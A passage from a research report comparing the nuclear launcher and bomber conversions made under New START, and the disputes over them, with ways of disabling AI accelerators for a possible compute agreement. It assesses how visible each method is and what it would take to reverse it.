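- removed the relevant cable connectors;
- capped the ends of the relevant wire bundles.

The switch is part of the equipment a crew uses to unlock a nuclear weapon. Without it, a B-52H could still lift the weapon, but the crew could not use the weapon as designed. The change was therefore closely tied to the counted capability. It was also tiny relative to the airplane and did not affect the airframe, engines or weapons bay.

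Inspectors needed a way to tell the converted airplanes from the others. Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of the command, said modified aircraft would carry a box visible from outside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2026 the easier sign to spot was on the bombers that had kept their nuclear role. According to TWZ, these have two prominent antennas, one on each side of the rear fuselage.

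Like the paint on eliminated missile launchers, these marks help inspectors sort the fleet but prove little about the equipment inside. Inspectors still had to go aboard to see the blocking plate and the capped wires.

Even inside the airplane, inspectors could establish only so much. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) suggest in *After New START* that Russia objected to the lack of any procedure for assessing whether certain electronic equipment in the weapons bay worked. An inspector can see that a box is missing, but it is much harder to show that no other box does the same job. Of all these cases, the B-52H is most like an accelerator with a function switched off in its electronics, because the outside looks much as it did before and the evidence lies in parts that the owner understands far better than the inspector does.

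The Air Force planned 42 conversions, but Russia's complaint concerned 41. Scappatura and Tanter also give 41: 30 airplanes in the active fleet, 10 in long-term storage and one lost in an accident. These figures do not account for the 42nd airplane. The United States and Russia seem to have disagreed only about whether the work was enough, not about how many bombers the Air Force had worked on.

### The dispute over 56 Trident tubes

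The other 14 Ohio-class submarines still carry Trident missiles. To help meet the limit of 800, the Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each boat, 56 in all. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that this left 20 missiles per submarine and 280 counted launchers, of which no more than 240 were deployed at a time because two submarines were assumed to be in overhaul.

A device called a gas generator pushes a Trident out of its tube with a burst of gas, and the missile's own motor ignites only after it has left the tube. The Navy removed the gas generators from the four tubes and bolted their covers shut. In this state the tubes cannot launch anything, but they are still deep and wide enough for a Trident.

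On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia announced that it had met them and complained that the United States had not. It said the Americans had converted 56 tubes and 41 B-52Hs in a way that prevented Russia from confirming that they were "incapable" of using nuclear weapons. It also objected to the treatment of four training silos. Counting all of these would have raised the American total to 901, which is 101 over the limit on launchers and bombers, so American compliance with that limit depended on whether the conversions were valid.

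Russia's main argument was that the conversion was reversible. The Navy could replace the gas generators and unbolt the covers, and the tubes would work again. The United States did not seriously dispute this. It replied that New START required a launcher to be incapable of firing a missile but did not require the change to be permanent. While the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled.

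On a first reading, the treaty supports Russia's position. It gave each side the right to confirm the results of a conversion, and that right would mean little if the converting side could judge its own work. A full-size tube without its gas generator also looks more like an empty launcher than a former one, and New START counted empty launchers under the limit of 800. The Navy could have filled the tubes with concrete to remove them from the count.

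The protocol's detailed rules for submarine tubes weaken this case considerably. They allowed the owner to use any one of several listed procedures. One was to reduce the height or diameter of the tube until it could no longer hold the owner's smallest submarine-launched missile, which concrete would have achieved. Another was to remove components essential to a launch, such as the gas generator. The Navy had used a method that the treaty expressly offered. Russia could still point to the general requirement that it be able to confirm the result, but its complaint was now about the quality of a permitted procedure.

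The component rule also had a weakness, because which components are essential varies with the design. The tubes for Russia's liquid-fuelled Sineva missile reportedly have no gas generators, so an American inspector could not have treated their absence as a sign of conversion. A limit on tube width works for any design because it is set against the size of the missile. An agreement on chips that named one component would have the same problem with makers who arrange their hardware differently.

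Filling the tubes with concrete would have added weight, which matters on a submarine that has to balance its buoyancy, although a partial filling might have shortened the tube enough. Russia had reportedly complained about the expense of conversion and elimination under START I, which was one reason New START gave owners more choice of method. The United States later used that freedom to adopt a method that Russia distrusted.

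The Navy has not published the cost of restoring the tubes, and the work probably takes more than a day because launch equipment must be refitted and tested. But the boats return to port regularly, the other 20 tubes on each boat keep crews and workshops in practice, and the Navy already uses the same replacement parts. The same conditions made Hiei easier to rebuild.

#### Talks without a settlement

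In 2017 the two governments considered issuing a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they did not issue one. Russia's position hardened after the public complaint of February 2018. That spring Vladimir Ermakov, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said Russia would discuss extending New START only if the United States returned to full compliance.

The Congressional Research Service reports that at their Helsinki summit in July 2018, Vladimir Putin gave Donald Trump a document proposing to extend the treaty once the two sides had resolved "existing problems related to the Treaty implementation". In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, repeated that the two sides could not discuss an extension until the United States had dealt with Russia's concerns about conversion.

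Russia eventually dropped that condition, and the two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 without publicly settling the dispute. According to TWZ, it is unclear what the United States may have done to the B-52Hs in the meantime to meet Russian concerns. Russia seems to have judged that the limits mattered more than the 97 disputed tubes and bombers. That is militarily plausible, because the United States could have added warheads to its existing missiles far more easily than reopened tubes.

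The American reply to Russia had relied on continuing inspection, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused in August 2022 to let them resume, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. By then the two sides had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026). Russian inspectors were unable to check the bolted covers and capped wires for almost six years before the treaty expired.

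Scappatura and Tanter note that the suspension followed almost five years of Russian dissatisfaction with the checks on converted bombers. Given the war, it would be wrong to treat that dissatisfaction as the cause. Still, a conversion that is easy to reverse is only as reliable as the inspections that follow it, and either side can end those inspections for reasons unrelated to the converted items.

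#### Four training silos

The United States and Russia disagreed over how to classify four silos in which crews practised maintenance. The silos were at the three US bases for land-based missiles, two of them at F.E. Warren in Wyoming. START I had counted them as "silo training launchers". Under New START the United States called them "training silos" and did not count them, and Russia objected that the treaty had no such category.

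New START defined a silo training launcher as a full-scale launcher. The United States argued that a replica that could never launch a missile was not full-scale, whatever its dimensions. This seems the better reading, and the disputed fact was easy to check, since F.E. Warren had once opened its training silo to public tours. But only the silos' name had changed since the previous treaty, and an owner who reclassifies an item without altering it should expect to be asked for a demonstration. The same would apply to a company that relabelled accelerators as teaching or test equipment.

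### After 5 February 2026

New START expired without the United States answering Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A week later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*). The treaty's expiry left the United States free to restore anything it had converted.

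A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 already allowed the Secretary of the Air Force to reconvert the B-52Hs once New START was no longer in force. According to Scappatura and Tanter, if the government uses this authority, work has to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. They stress that the law does not make reconversion automatic, although they call it "Congressionally-mandated" in their introduction. The law also leaves open whether it covers the 10 airplanes in storage.

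No order to use this authority is publicly known, and so far there is no evidence that any airplane has been restored. Soon after the expiry, a spokesperson for Global Strike Command told TWZ that the command could convert the whole B-52 fleet back "if directed by the President". TWZ also reported that the government had set out no specific plan to enlarge the arsenal.

The Air Force's estimate for restoring nuclear weapons capability to some B-52s is very low, at $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Scappatura and Tanter apply that estimate to about 30 bombers, which works out to $150,000 per airplane. The $4.5 million total is about one part in 210,000 of the $946 billion that the Congressional Budget Office projects for American nuclear forces between 2025 and 2034, as cited by Kristensen and colleagues.

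Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, did not accept the figure. He said in 2024 that restoration would be very expensive and would add to the cost of keeping the B-52s flying until 2050. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the Air Force, was less worried. He thought the wiring was probably still in place and mechanics could reinstall the missing parts. Brian Knight, of the Air Force's B-52 programme office, called the work "relatively easy". The list of removed parts in the Russian letter supports their view. The estimate may leave out certification, crew training and security at the bases, which could explain part of Smith's objection.

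The Air Force has given no timetable for restoring the airplanes, but it converted 41 of them in less than two years, starting in the summer of 2015 and finishing by March 2017, at a peacetime pace and around their normal flying. Restoring 30 should take no longer. The law sets a deadline of 2029, but a government in a hurry could presumably finish much sooner.

Gunzinger described the conversion as a hedge against an uncertain future, and the hedge was credible because restoration was cheap. For the United States, this was an advantage of the method. It also confirms Russia's claim since 2018 that the United States had not given up the capability.

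Scappatura and Tanter calculate that restoring the converted bombers would increase the nuclear-capable fleet from 46 to 76, and its maximum load from 920 nuclear cruise missiles to 1,520. But they put the stock of these missiles at about 500, which 25 fully loaded B-52Hs could carry. The AGM-86B cruise missile is the only nuclear weapon that the B-52 is authorised to use, according to TWZ, and its replacement is still in development. Until more missiles exist, the 30 restored bombers would give the Air Force more flexibility and let it spread its weapons across more aircraft, but would add hardly any weapons to launch. The cost of reversing a conversion therefore measures the threat only when the owner is short of the converted item.

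The evidence on the submarine tubes is thinner and harder to interpret. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), a news brief published five days after New START expired, states that the Navy had begun putting more intercontinental missiles on some submarines. If that is literally true, the Navy must have reopened converted tubes, because 20 missiles already filled the 20 working ones. But "intercontinental ballistic missile" is the term for land-based missiles, so the wording is loose. The brief may be describing extra warheads on missiles already aboard, which would be quicker to add than missiles in reopened tubes. TWZ notes that a Trident can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on the type, and that the Navy often loaded fewer to stay within the treaty. With around 1,000 warheads on 240 missiles, the average was about four.

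A later article, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), points the same way. Howard, a serving naval officer, writes in the October issue of the US Naval Institute's magazine that 20 tubes per boat "remain operational after New START conversion". Howard argues for more launch capacity at sea and so had good reason to mention any reopened tubes. The Navy had most likely not restored the 56 tubes eight months after the treaty ended, though neither source settles the question.

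Howard's arithmetic also shows how an owner may keep counting disabled equipment as capacity. The Navy's planned replacement, the Columbia class, will have 12 submarines with 16 tubes each, or 192 in total. Howard calls this a cut of 43 per cent, measured from the original 336 tubes. Measured from the 280 that counted under New START, the cut is 31 per cent. Howard is counting the 56 bolted tubes as capacity that the Navy still has to lose. The Navy will lose them for good as the Ohio-class submarines retire, each with four converted tubes.

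## Engineering evidence: parts of an accelerator that can be disabled or removed

Converting a B-52H meant removing a switch, a box and some connectors. The owner of an accelerator has a wider choice, from changing a setting in software to drilling through the package. The resources needed to undo the change fall into four classes, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- a software update, which an operator can send to thousands of chips at once;
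- a board workshop, which can replace parts on the circuit board around the package;
- an advanced packaging plant, which can mount logic dies and memory on an interposer;
- a new die, which only a leading chip factory can make.

How much a mark reduces a chip's capacity depends on how the agreement measures capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, mentions total operations, operations per second and total processing performance (TPP) as possible measures. A chip slowed to a tenth of its speed loses nine-tenths of its TPP. But under a limit on the total operations in a training run, it could still do the same work by running ten times as long.

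### Limits set in firmware

Firmware controls a chip's clock speed and power, so it can keep the chip's performance far below what the hardware allows. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a research institute, under which a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already built into a processor. An H100 held at 1 per cent would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 158, far below any threshold in the US export controls.

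Data-centre operators already use milder limits. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how they can divide a rack of accelerators into groups that cannot exchange data over the fast links. Nvidia warns that changing the groups disrupts running work and advises doing it in a maintenance window. Another Nvidia guide covers excluding an accelerator from a server's link network and later removing it from the exclusion list. Operators need these functions to separate customers and isolate faulty chips, so the functions must be easy to reverse.

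A limit in a chip's firmware is harder to remove than an operator's setting, because chips such as the H100 check that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. A foreign customer would need the manufacturer's help or a security flaw to remove the limit, but a government could order a company in its own country to sign a version without it. A firmware limit on an Nvidia chip would therefore be better evidence that the chip is disabled if its owner is Chinese than if its owner is American.

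Fuses can prevent an owner from going back to older, unrestricted firmware, but the manufacturer can still sign a newer unrestricted version. On its production line, Nvidia burns what it calls ratchet fuses, which store a minimum version number. Nvidia can raise that number after finding a flaw.

A limit in read-only memory would be much stronger. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, nobody can digitally edit firmware stored there, such as the code that runs first when a chip starts. Removing the limit would require a new die, but so would adding it, so this method can't be used on existing accelerators. A flaw in the read-only code would also be permanent. The paper reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification.

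A firmware limit changes nothing that an inspector could see, even inside the package. Evidence would have to come from testing the chip's speed or from the chip's own report, which may depend on the same firmware.

### Fuses that switch off cores

An electronic fuse is a narrow strip of conductor on the die. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a hardware-security paper, explains that an applied voltage moves the strip's atoms until the strip breaks. An antifuse instead starts as an open circuit, and the voltage creates a conducting path through a thin layer of insulation. Nvidia's developer guide for its Tegra processors states that a blown fuse cannot be restored.

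envytools' *PFUSE*, part of an independent project that documents older Nvidia graphics chips, lists fuse settings that disable clusters of cores and sections of memory. The factory sets these values, and software cannot override them later.

The H100's logic die has 144 core blocks, according to Nvidia's 2022 white paper on the chip. Nvidia sells one version with 132 blocks switched on and another with 114. At a fixed clock speed, TPP falls in proportion to the number of active blocks. The 132-block version would have to lose 92 blocks to get below the old US threshold of 4,800, leaving 40 blocks and a TPP of 4,795.

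With 92 blocks disabled, the chip would go back over the TPP threshold of 4,800 if its clock ran just 1 per cent faster. Disabling the blocks also reduces power draw, which leaves room to raise the clock. If the clock limit is in firmware, a software update could undo part of what the fuses were meant to guarantee. Leaving only 30 blocks on would be safer, because the chip would have a TPP of about 3,600 and need a clock a third faster to reach 4,800.

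Switching off cores has little effect on memory. With 40 active blocks, an H100 can still do about 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Under the roofline model, a program that does 100 operations per byte could reach 335 trillion on the intact chip, so it would lose only about 10 per cent. A program that does 300 operations per byte would lose the full 70 per cent. In a July 2026 article on Rubin, its latest design, Nvidia describes the stage when a model generates text as fundamentally limited by the memory system. A chip that has lost most of its cores could therefore still run existing models well, even though it would be poor at training new ones.

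#### Switching off number formats

Accelerators get most of their speed from special units that multiply tables of short numbers. According to the white paper's preliminary figures, the H100 does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with these units and 120 trillion without them. Switching them off would cut TPP from 16,000 to 1,920, a loss of 88 per cent. The chip could still run scientific simulations, many of which need 64-bit numbers, at up to half its normal speed. The CFE Treaty similarly let a helicopter keep its guns after losing its guided-weapon equipment. Switching off the units would probably require a die designed with a fuse for the purpose.

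Switching off only the shortest number formats has a much smaller effect on TPP. The H100 does 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. TPP is speed multiplied by the length of the number in bits, so both formats give 16,000, and an H100 without its 8-bit format would have the same TPP.

The gap between the fall in training speed and the fall in TPP is wider on Rubin. Nvidia's specifications list 35,000 trillion operations per second for training in its 4-bit format and 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. If fuses removed every format shorter than 16 bits, the fastest training speed would fall by 89 per cent, but TPP would fall by only 54 per cent, from 140,000 to 64,000. An agreement that counted chips by TPP would give the owner too little credit for such a change.

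#### Who can blow the fuse, and who can see it

Some chips let the owner blow fuses through software. Nvidia's Tegra guide describes such an interface, but the company's ratchet fuses can be set only on its production line. If the fuses that control cores on existing accelerators also require factory equipment, a state could not use them to disable its stockpile without the manufacturer's help.

Nothing on the outside of the package reveals a blown fuse. An electron microscope can show the broken strip, as *Defense-in-Depth* illustrates with a Qualcomm modem chip, but only after the chip is taken apart. Antifuses are harder to find this way. A hardware-security paper, *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018), adds that a partial breakdown of the insulation looks very much like intact material. A fuse meant as treaty evidence should therefore be an ordinary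 one that leaves a visible gap. A chip that will stay in use can be checked only with an electrical reading or a performance test.

### Why a blown fuse may not disable anything

A fuse stores a one or a zero and does not normally carry the power that runs a core. When the chip starts, a sensing circuit reads the fuse and copies its value into a register, a small on-chip memory. The circuits that keep the cores off respond to that copy.

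Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a hobbyists' page on the Tegra chip in the Nintendo Switch games console, describes registers that hold copies of the values read from certain fuses. If someone could change such a copy, or the signal that runs from it to the cores, the cores would work even though the fuse was still blown. The disablement is therefore secure only if every circuit between the fuse and the cores is hard to change.

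According to the Switchbrew wiki, the same chip has a mode that bypasses the fuses, but only on units whose "production mode" fuse has not been blown. On a chip with such a bypass, a blown core fuse disables the cores only if the production-mode fuse is also blown. Other designs may well have something similar, because manufacturers need a way to try out settings before making them permanent. Switchbrew describes a games-console chip, so it does not prove that any data-centre accelerator has a bypass, but inspectors would have to rule one out.

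Nvidia's *efuse Utility*, a guide to a tool that reads fuses electrically on networking chips, states that the tool works only while the chip's firmware is running. The tool skips readings that fail or return invalid data. An inspector using a similar tool on an accelerator would have to trust the firmware as well as the fuse.

A blown fuse is among the hardest marks to reverse if the circuits around it are sound, because the owner would need a new die. But if software can exploit a flaw in one of those circuits, the fuse is among the easiest marks to reverse. Inspectors may be unable to tell which is true without design documents that manufacturers keep secret. Russian inspectors had a similar difficulty with the B-52H's electronics.

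### Circuits cut by laser

A factory can also cut metal connections on a die with a laser. Memory makers have long done this to replace faulty rows of cells with spare ones. Many of these connections, like fuses, only store a setting that a sensing circuit must read. Cutting the wires that supply a core with power or data would be more reliable, because no register or firmware could reconnect them.

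The laser has to reach the wiring, which is easy while the die is still part of a wafer. In a finished accelerator, the wired side of the die faces down towards the interposer, so an owner would have to take the package apart to reach it. Laser cutting therefore suits chips that a manufacturer builds in a reduced form but is of little use for accelerators already in service.

Cutting part of a chip with a laser has the same effect as switching that part off with a fuse, so what the chip loses and what it can still do depend on which part is cut. The cut is visible under a microscope once the die is out of its package, but removing the die usually ruins the chip. Specialist laboratories can rejoin a few wires on a single die to find faults, but restoring a stockpile would in practice require new dies.

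### Links and connectors

The links between accelerators are the easiest parts to disconnect visibly. On one version of the H100, three separate bridges join a pair of cards. An inspector who opened the server could see that the bridges were missing, but a technician could refit them in minutes.

A link that reads as inactive in an electrical test may still be ready for use. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note, the H100's logic die has 18 links, but the version it describes uses 12 and keeps 6 on standby in case others fail.

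In larger servers, the links run through connectors and wiring on a shared circuit board. Removing a connector takes more work to reverse, but replacing a part on a board is routine. Microchip, a chip maker, publishes general guidance on it and advises against reusing the removed part. The owner could also move the accelerator to an undamaged board, because the missing connector would mark the board and not the package, which would be the unit counted under the agreement. If the change has to stay with the package, fuses would have to switch off the link circuits on the logic die.

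An H100 with no NVLink would fall back on PCIe, the ordinary connection between a chip and its server. Nvidia's white paper describes a 600-gigabyte-per-second NVLink bridge as nearly five times as fast as PCIe, which puts PCIe at about 128 gigabytes per second. The chip would lose about 86 per cent of its 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips. The server loads programs and data through PCIe, so the owner cannot remove it, and reducing bandwidth further would require a speed limit.

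Ansari cites a proposal for such a limit, which would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. If several such groups trained copies of a trillion-weight model and exchanged corrections of two bytes per weight, each exchange would be 2,000 gigabytes. That would take 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second and about two seconds at 900 gigabytes per second. A thousand words of text take up a few kilobytes, so the group could still run a model for many users.

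Slow connections are becoming less of an obstacle to training. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, using methods that exchange data less often. The largest of these models is a hundredth of the size of the one in the example, so this does not show that the largest models can be trained this way. But a bandwidth limit chosen today could become too generous, and a limit set by blowing a fuse cannot be tightened later. Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth would block the largest training runs but allow other uses.

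### Memory switched off or removed

Fuses can also switch off memory. The H100's logic die has room for six stacks of HBM and 12 circuits to control them, but the chip uses only five stacks and 10 of the circuits. Each stack adds about 16 gigabytes of capacity and 670 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. With only one stack enabled, an H100 would run a program that does 100 operations per byte read from memory at 67 trillion operations per second instead of 335 trillion. The other four stacks would still be in the package, and keeping them off would depend on the circuits that sense the fuses, as with any other fuse setting.

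Removing the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks gives stronger evidence that a chip has been disabled, because other memory cannot make up for the lost bandwidth. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes HBM's advantage to its very wide connection, which gives it far more bandwidth per package than any other type of memory.

An H100 without HBM would still have about 84 megabytes of fast memory on the logic die, roughly a thousandth of its normal capacity and enough for the weights of a network with about 42 million parameters. The weights of a larger network would have to come from the server over PCIe, at about 4 per cent of the normal memory bandwidth. If the chip performed 100 operations per byte transferred, it would reach 13 trillion operations per second, just over 1 per cent of its peak. This estimate is generous, since Nvidia has no obvious reason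 to write firmware that starts an H100 without HBM.

Newer designs would keep more of their capability without HBM. On systems that combine Nvidia's own processors with its accelerators, such as the GB200, the accelerator can address the processor's memory directly, according to Nvidia's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)*. Rubin's connection to that memory runs at up to 1.8 terabytes per second, shared between two accelerators, or 0.9 terabytes per second each. A Rubin without HBM would therefore have less than 5 per cent of its normal memory bandwidth, but still about a quarter of an intact H100's. A rule that required a fixed percentage loss would leave disabled chips with more capability in each generation.

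#### Putting the memory back

Reattaching HBM requires an advanced packaging plant. The solder contacts between chips in large packages are about 35 micrometres apart, less than the width of most human hairs. SemiAnalysis expects short circuits and failed contacts to become much more likely below 25 micrometres. The stacks are also fragile. An HBM die is roughly one twenty-fifth as thick as an ordinary memory die, according to Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that one unrecoverable defect in one die ruins the whole stack.

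Manufacturers generally treat packaging as final. *CATCH* (2025), a model of chip-packaging costs, assumes that the maker throws away an entire assembly, including its good dies, when a test finds a bad die too late. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives a formula for the value lost this way for each working package:

loss = value of the good dies × (1 / (yⁿ × z) − 1)

Here y is the chance of attaching one chip successfully, n is the number of chips, and z is the chance of attaching the interposer to the rest of the package. An H100 has six active chips: one logic die and five memory stacks. If every step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the loss is about 7 per cent of the value of the good dies. At a 95 per cent success rate, the loss rises to 43 per cent. A plant working with used dies would probably do worse than one assembling new parts, and each failure could destroy a logic die. These losses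 would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government that could not get new logic dies.

A future switch to hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly without solder, could make restoration harder. *Reworkable Die to Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes*, a paper from Adeia, which licenses the technology, describes a short period after bonding when a plant can remove a defective die before the bond becomes permanent. HBM4, the memory generation used in Rubin, still has solder contacts.

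#### Why the bare logic die is still valuable

Removing the HBM leaves the logic die, the most complex part of the accelerator, intact. Huawei's case shows how useful such dies can be. It bought around 2.9 million dies through the intermediary Sophgo, according to press coverage copied on the SemiWiki forum. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*, a 2025 summary of SemiAnalysis's research, states that Huawei had the capacity to make 805,000 Ascend 910C accelerators a year but lacked the HBM to do so. An owner with similar capacity and a store of bare logic dies would need only HBM to make a large number of accelerators.

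The removed stacks are also valuable and would need to be counted or destroyed. SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* reproduces a SemiAnalysis report on HBM that reached China packaged with a cheap logic die. The analysts believed that buyers could recover the memory by desoldering it, probably because the packager had used weak solder to make this easy. The case shows that HBM can be worth salvaging, but an ordinary accelerator is not designed for easy disassembly. Demand for salvaged stacks would also be strong, since the research firm TrendForce expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027, according to I-Connect007.

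Under an agreement between the United States and China, reversal would be harder for China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all based in the United States or allied countries, make nearly all advanced HBM. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* judged that, as of late 2025, they were more than two generations ahead of the HBM2 made by CXMT, China's leading memory company. The United States could buy replacement stacks, while China might have to use its stockpile or slower memory. China could reasonably object that the same mark restricted it much more than the United States.

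Missing memory stacks are visible once someone has removed the heat sink and, on some models, a metal lid. A visible stack is weaker evidence, because it may be a dummy. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* notes that the H100 has five active stacks and one dummy. Dummies help keep the package flat, so an owner who removed memory might need to fit more of them. An inspector would then see six blocks beside the logic die whether the H100 was working or disabled.

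### Packages drilled, crushed or burnt out

Destroying the chip is elimination, not conversion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several ways for a chip to disable itself when someone tampers with it:

- blowing fuses;
- erasing calibration constants, the values that tune its connections to the outside;
- applying a voltage high enough to break transistors;
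- releasing acid onto the silicon;
- heating a material that expands and shatters the chip.

These methods are not equally permanent. A manufacturer might be able to measure lost calibration constants again and restore them, which could return the chip to work without new parts. Broken transistors would require a new die, but the package would look undamaged. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes a security processor that IBM built inside a shell that could erase the processor's data and burn fuses after an intrusion. An owner destroying chips under an agreement, with inspectors present, would not need such a device and could use a drill or a crusher.

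A hole is obvious from outside, but what it destroys depends on its position. Nvidia's GB100 has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B200 Analysis Reveals HBM3E Supplier and Advanced Packaging Innovation*. One hole through the middle of a logic die might leave the other die and several stacks intact. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the logic dies, memory and interposer are separable, so someone could take a package apart and reassemble it.

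Cutting an accelerator apart between the chips on its interposer could leave the chips usable, much as cutting a bomber at an assembly joint could leave its sections usable. START I therefore required owners to cut off a bomber's tail somewhere other than the assembly joint. To leave nothing usable on an accelerator, an owner would have to drill through each logic die and each memory stack, which means ten places on the GB100. Crushing the whole package avoids having to check where the holes are, but it may destroy the serial number that shows which chip has been removed from the count.

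### Comparing the marks

The table compares the marks on capability removed, visibility and cost of reversal.

| Mark | Capability removed | Where it shows | Reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware limit | Up to nearly all of it, while the limit lasts | Electrically only | Software update |
| Cores switched off by fuses | Arithmetic speed; memory and links unaffected | Electrically, or under a microscope after dissection | New die, or a software update if the sensing circuits have a flaw |
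| Short number formats switched off by fuses | Much training speed, but perhaps no TPP | As for cores | As for cores |
| Circuits cut by laser | Depends on the circuit | Inside the package | New die |
| Link connectors removed | Training across many chips; single chips keep their speed | From outside, with the server open | Board workshop, or another board |
| Links switched off by fuses | As for connectors | Electrically, or after dissection | As for cores |
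| HBM switched off by fuses | Most training and running of large models, but no TPP | Electrically, or after dissection | As for cores |
| HBM removed | Nearly all training, but no TPP | Under the heat sink or lid | Packaging plant and new HBM |
| Package drilled or crushed | Everything, if the damage reaches every chip | From outside | New dies and HBM |

The ranking by class does not account for whether the owner must repeat the work for every chip. Finding a flaw in firmware or in a sensing circuit may take a skilled team many months, but the same attack would probably work on every chip of that model. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* points out that attackers often have more than one chip. The owner of 100,000 disabled accelerators could ruin hundreds while learning how to restore the rest.

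Replacing HBM takes money, five stacks of memory and time on a packaging line for every package. Those stacks and that line time could go to a new accelerator instead, so an owner with plenty of new logic dies would have little reason to restore old ones. Removing the memory is therefore most reliable when the owner can easily get logic dies, and least reliable when it is short of them and has spare HBM.

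A mark may not need to last forever. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators last about three years, or that owners move to a new generation every two years, and argues that this limits the damage from an attack. Three years looks short for an arms-control agreement, because older chips can matter for longer than that. In January 2026 the US government was still setting conditions for selling China the H200, which does arithmetic no faster than the H100 that Nvidia announced in 2022.

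## Market evidence: chips sold with reduced performance

Chip makers routinely sell chips with some parts disabled to customers who would prefer the whole chip. Some of these customers have tried to undo the change, and their results are the closest thing to a field test of the marks that an agreement might use.

### Binning

A factory makes many dies at once on a silicon wafer, and tiny defects land on them at random. A simple model gives the share of dies that escape:

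share without defects = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The GA100, the die in Nvidia's A100 accelerator (the H100's predecessor), has an area of 826 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's *CMP 170HX 10 GB*. If the factory leaves one defect in every 10 square centimetres, only 44 per cent of these dies will be perfect. Throwing the rest away would be expensive, so the maker tests each die, switches off the parts that don't work and sells the die as a product that doesn't need them, a practice called binning.

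Even the best products in a range usually don't use the whole chip. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, the GA100 die has 128 core blocks, but an A100 uses only 108. A die with a few bad blocks can therefore still be sold as an A100.

Makers also limit working dies. They may do this because a cheap product sells better than expected and there aren't enough faulty dies to fill the orders, or because they want to keep customers who can afford the expensive version from buying the cheap one. The buyer of a reduced chip can't tell whether the disabled parts are faulty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* makes this point about a card with most of its memory switched off, where the hidden memory might be faulty or Nvidia might simply have wanted a cheaper product.

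Inspectors may also be unable to tell whether a chip's disabled cores are faulty or sound. If they are faulty, the chip is safely disabled, because switching them on gains nothing, but a state could declare sound cores faulty. An agreement would do better to ignore such claims and calculate a chip's potential from the number of core blocks physically on the die. For the GA100 that means 128 blocks, not the 108 in Nvidia's specifications.

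### Nvidia's export versions

The US export rule of October 2022, which Justia (2022) reproduces, restricted chips that reached both the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had a link speed of 400.

Nothing else important changed. Nvidia's datasheet for one version of the A800 lists 6,912 cores, the same number as the A100. It gives a peak speed of 623.8 trillion operations per second for data with many zeros. The speed for ordinary data is half that, about 312 trillion, which matches the figure in Nvidia's *A100 datasheet*. The H800 was the same kind of product, based on the H100.

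The table uses the highest-memory versions of the A100 and A800 and the server versions of the other chips. Its figures for the H800 and H20 are the widely published ones.

| | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Link bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
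| H800 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |

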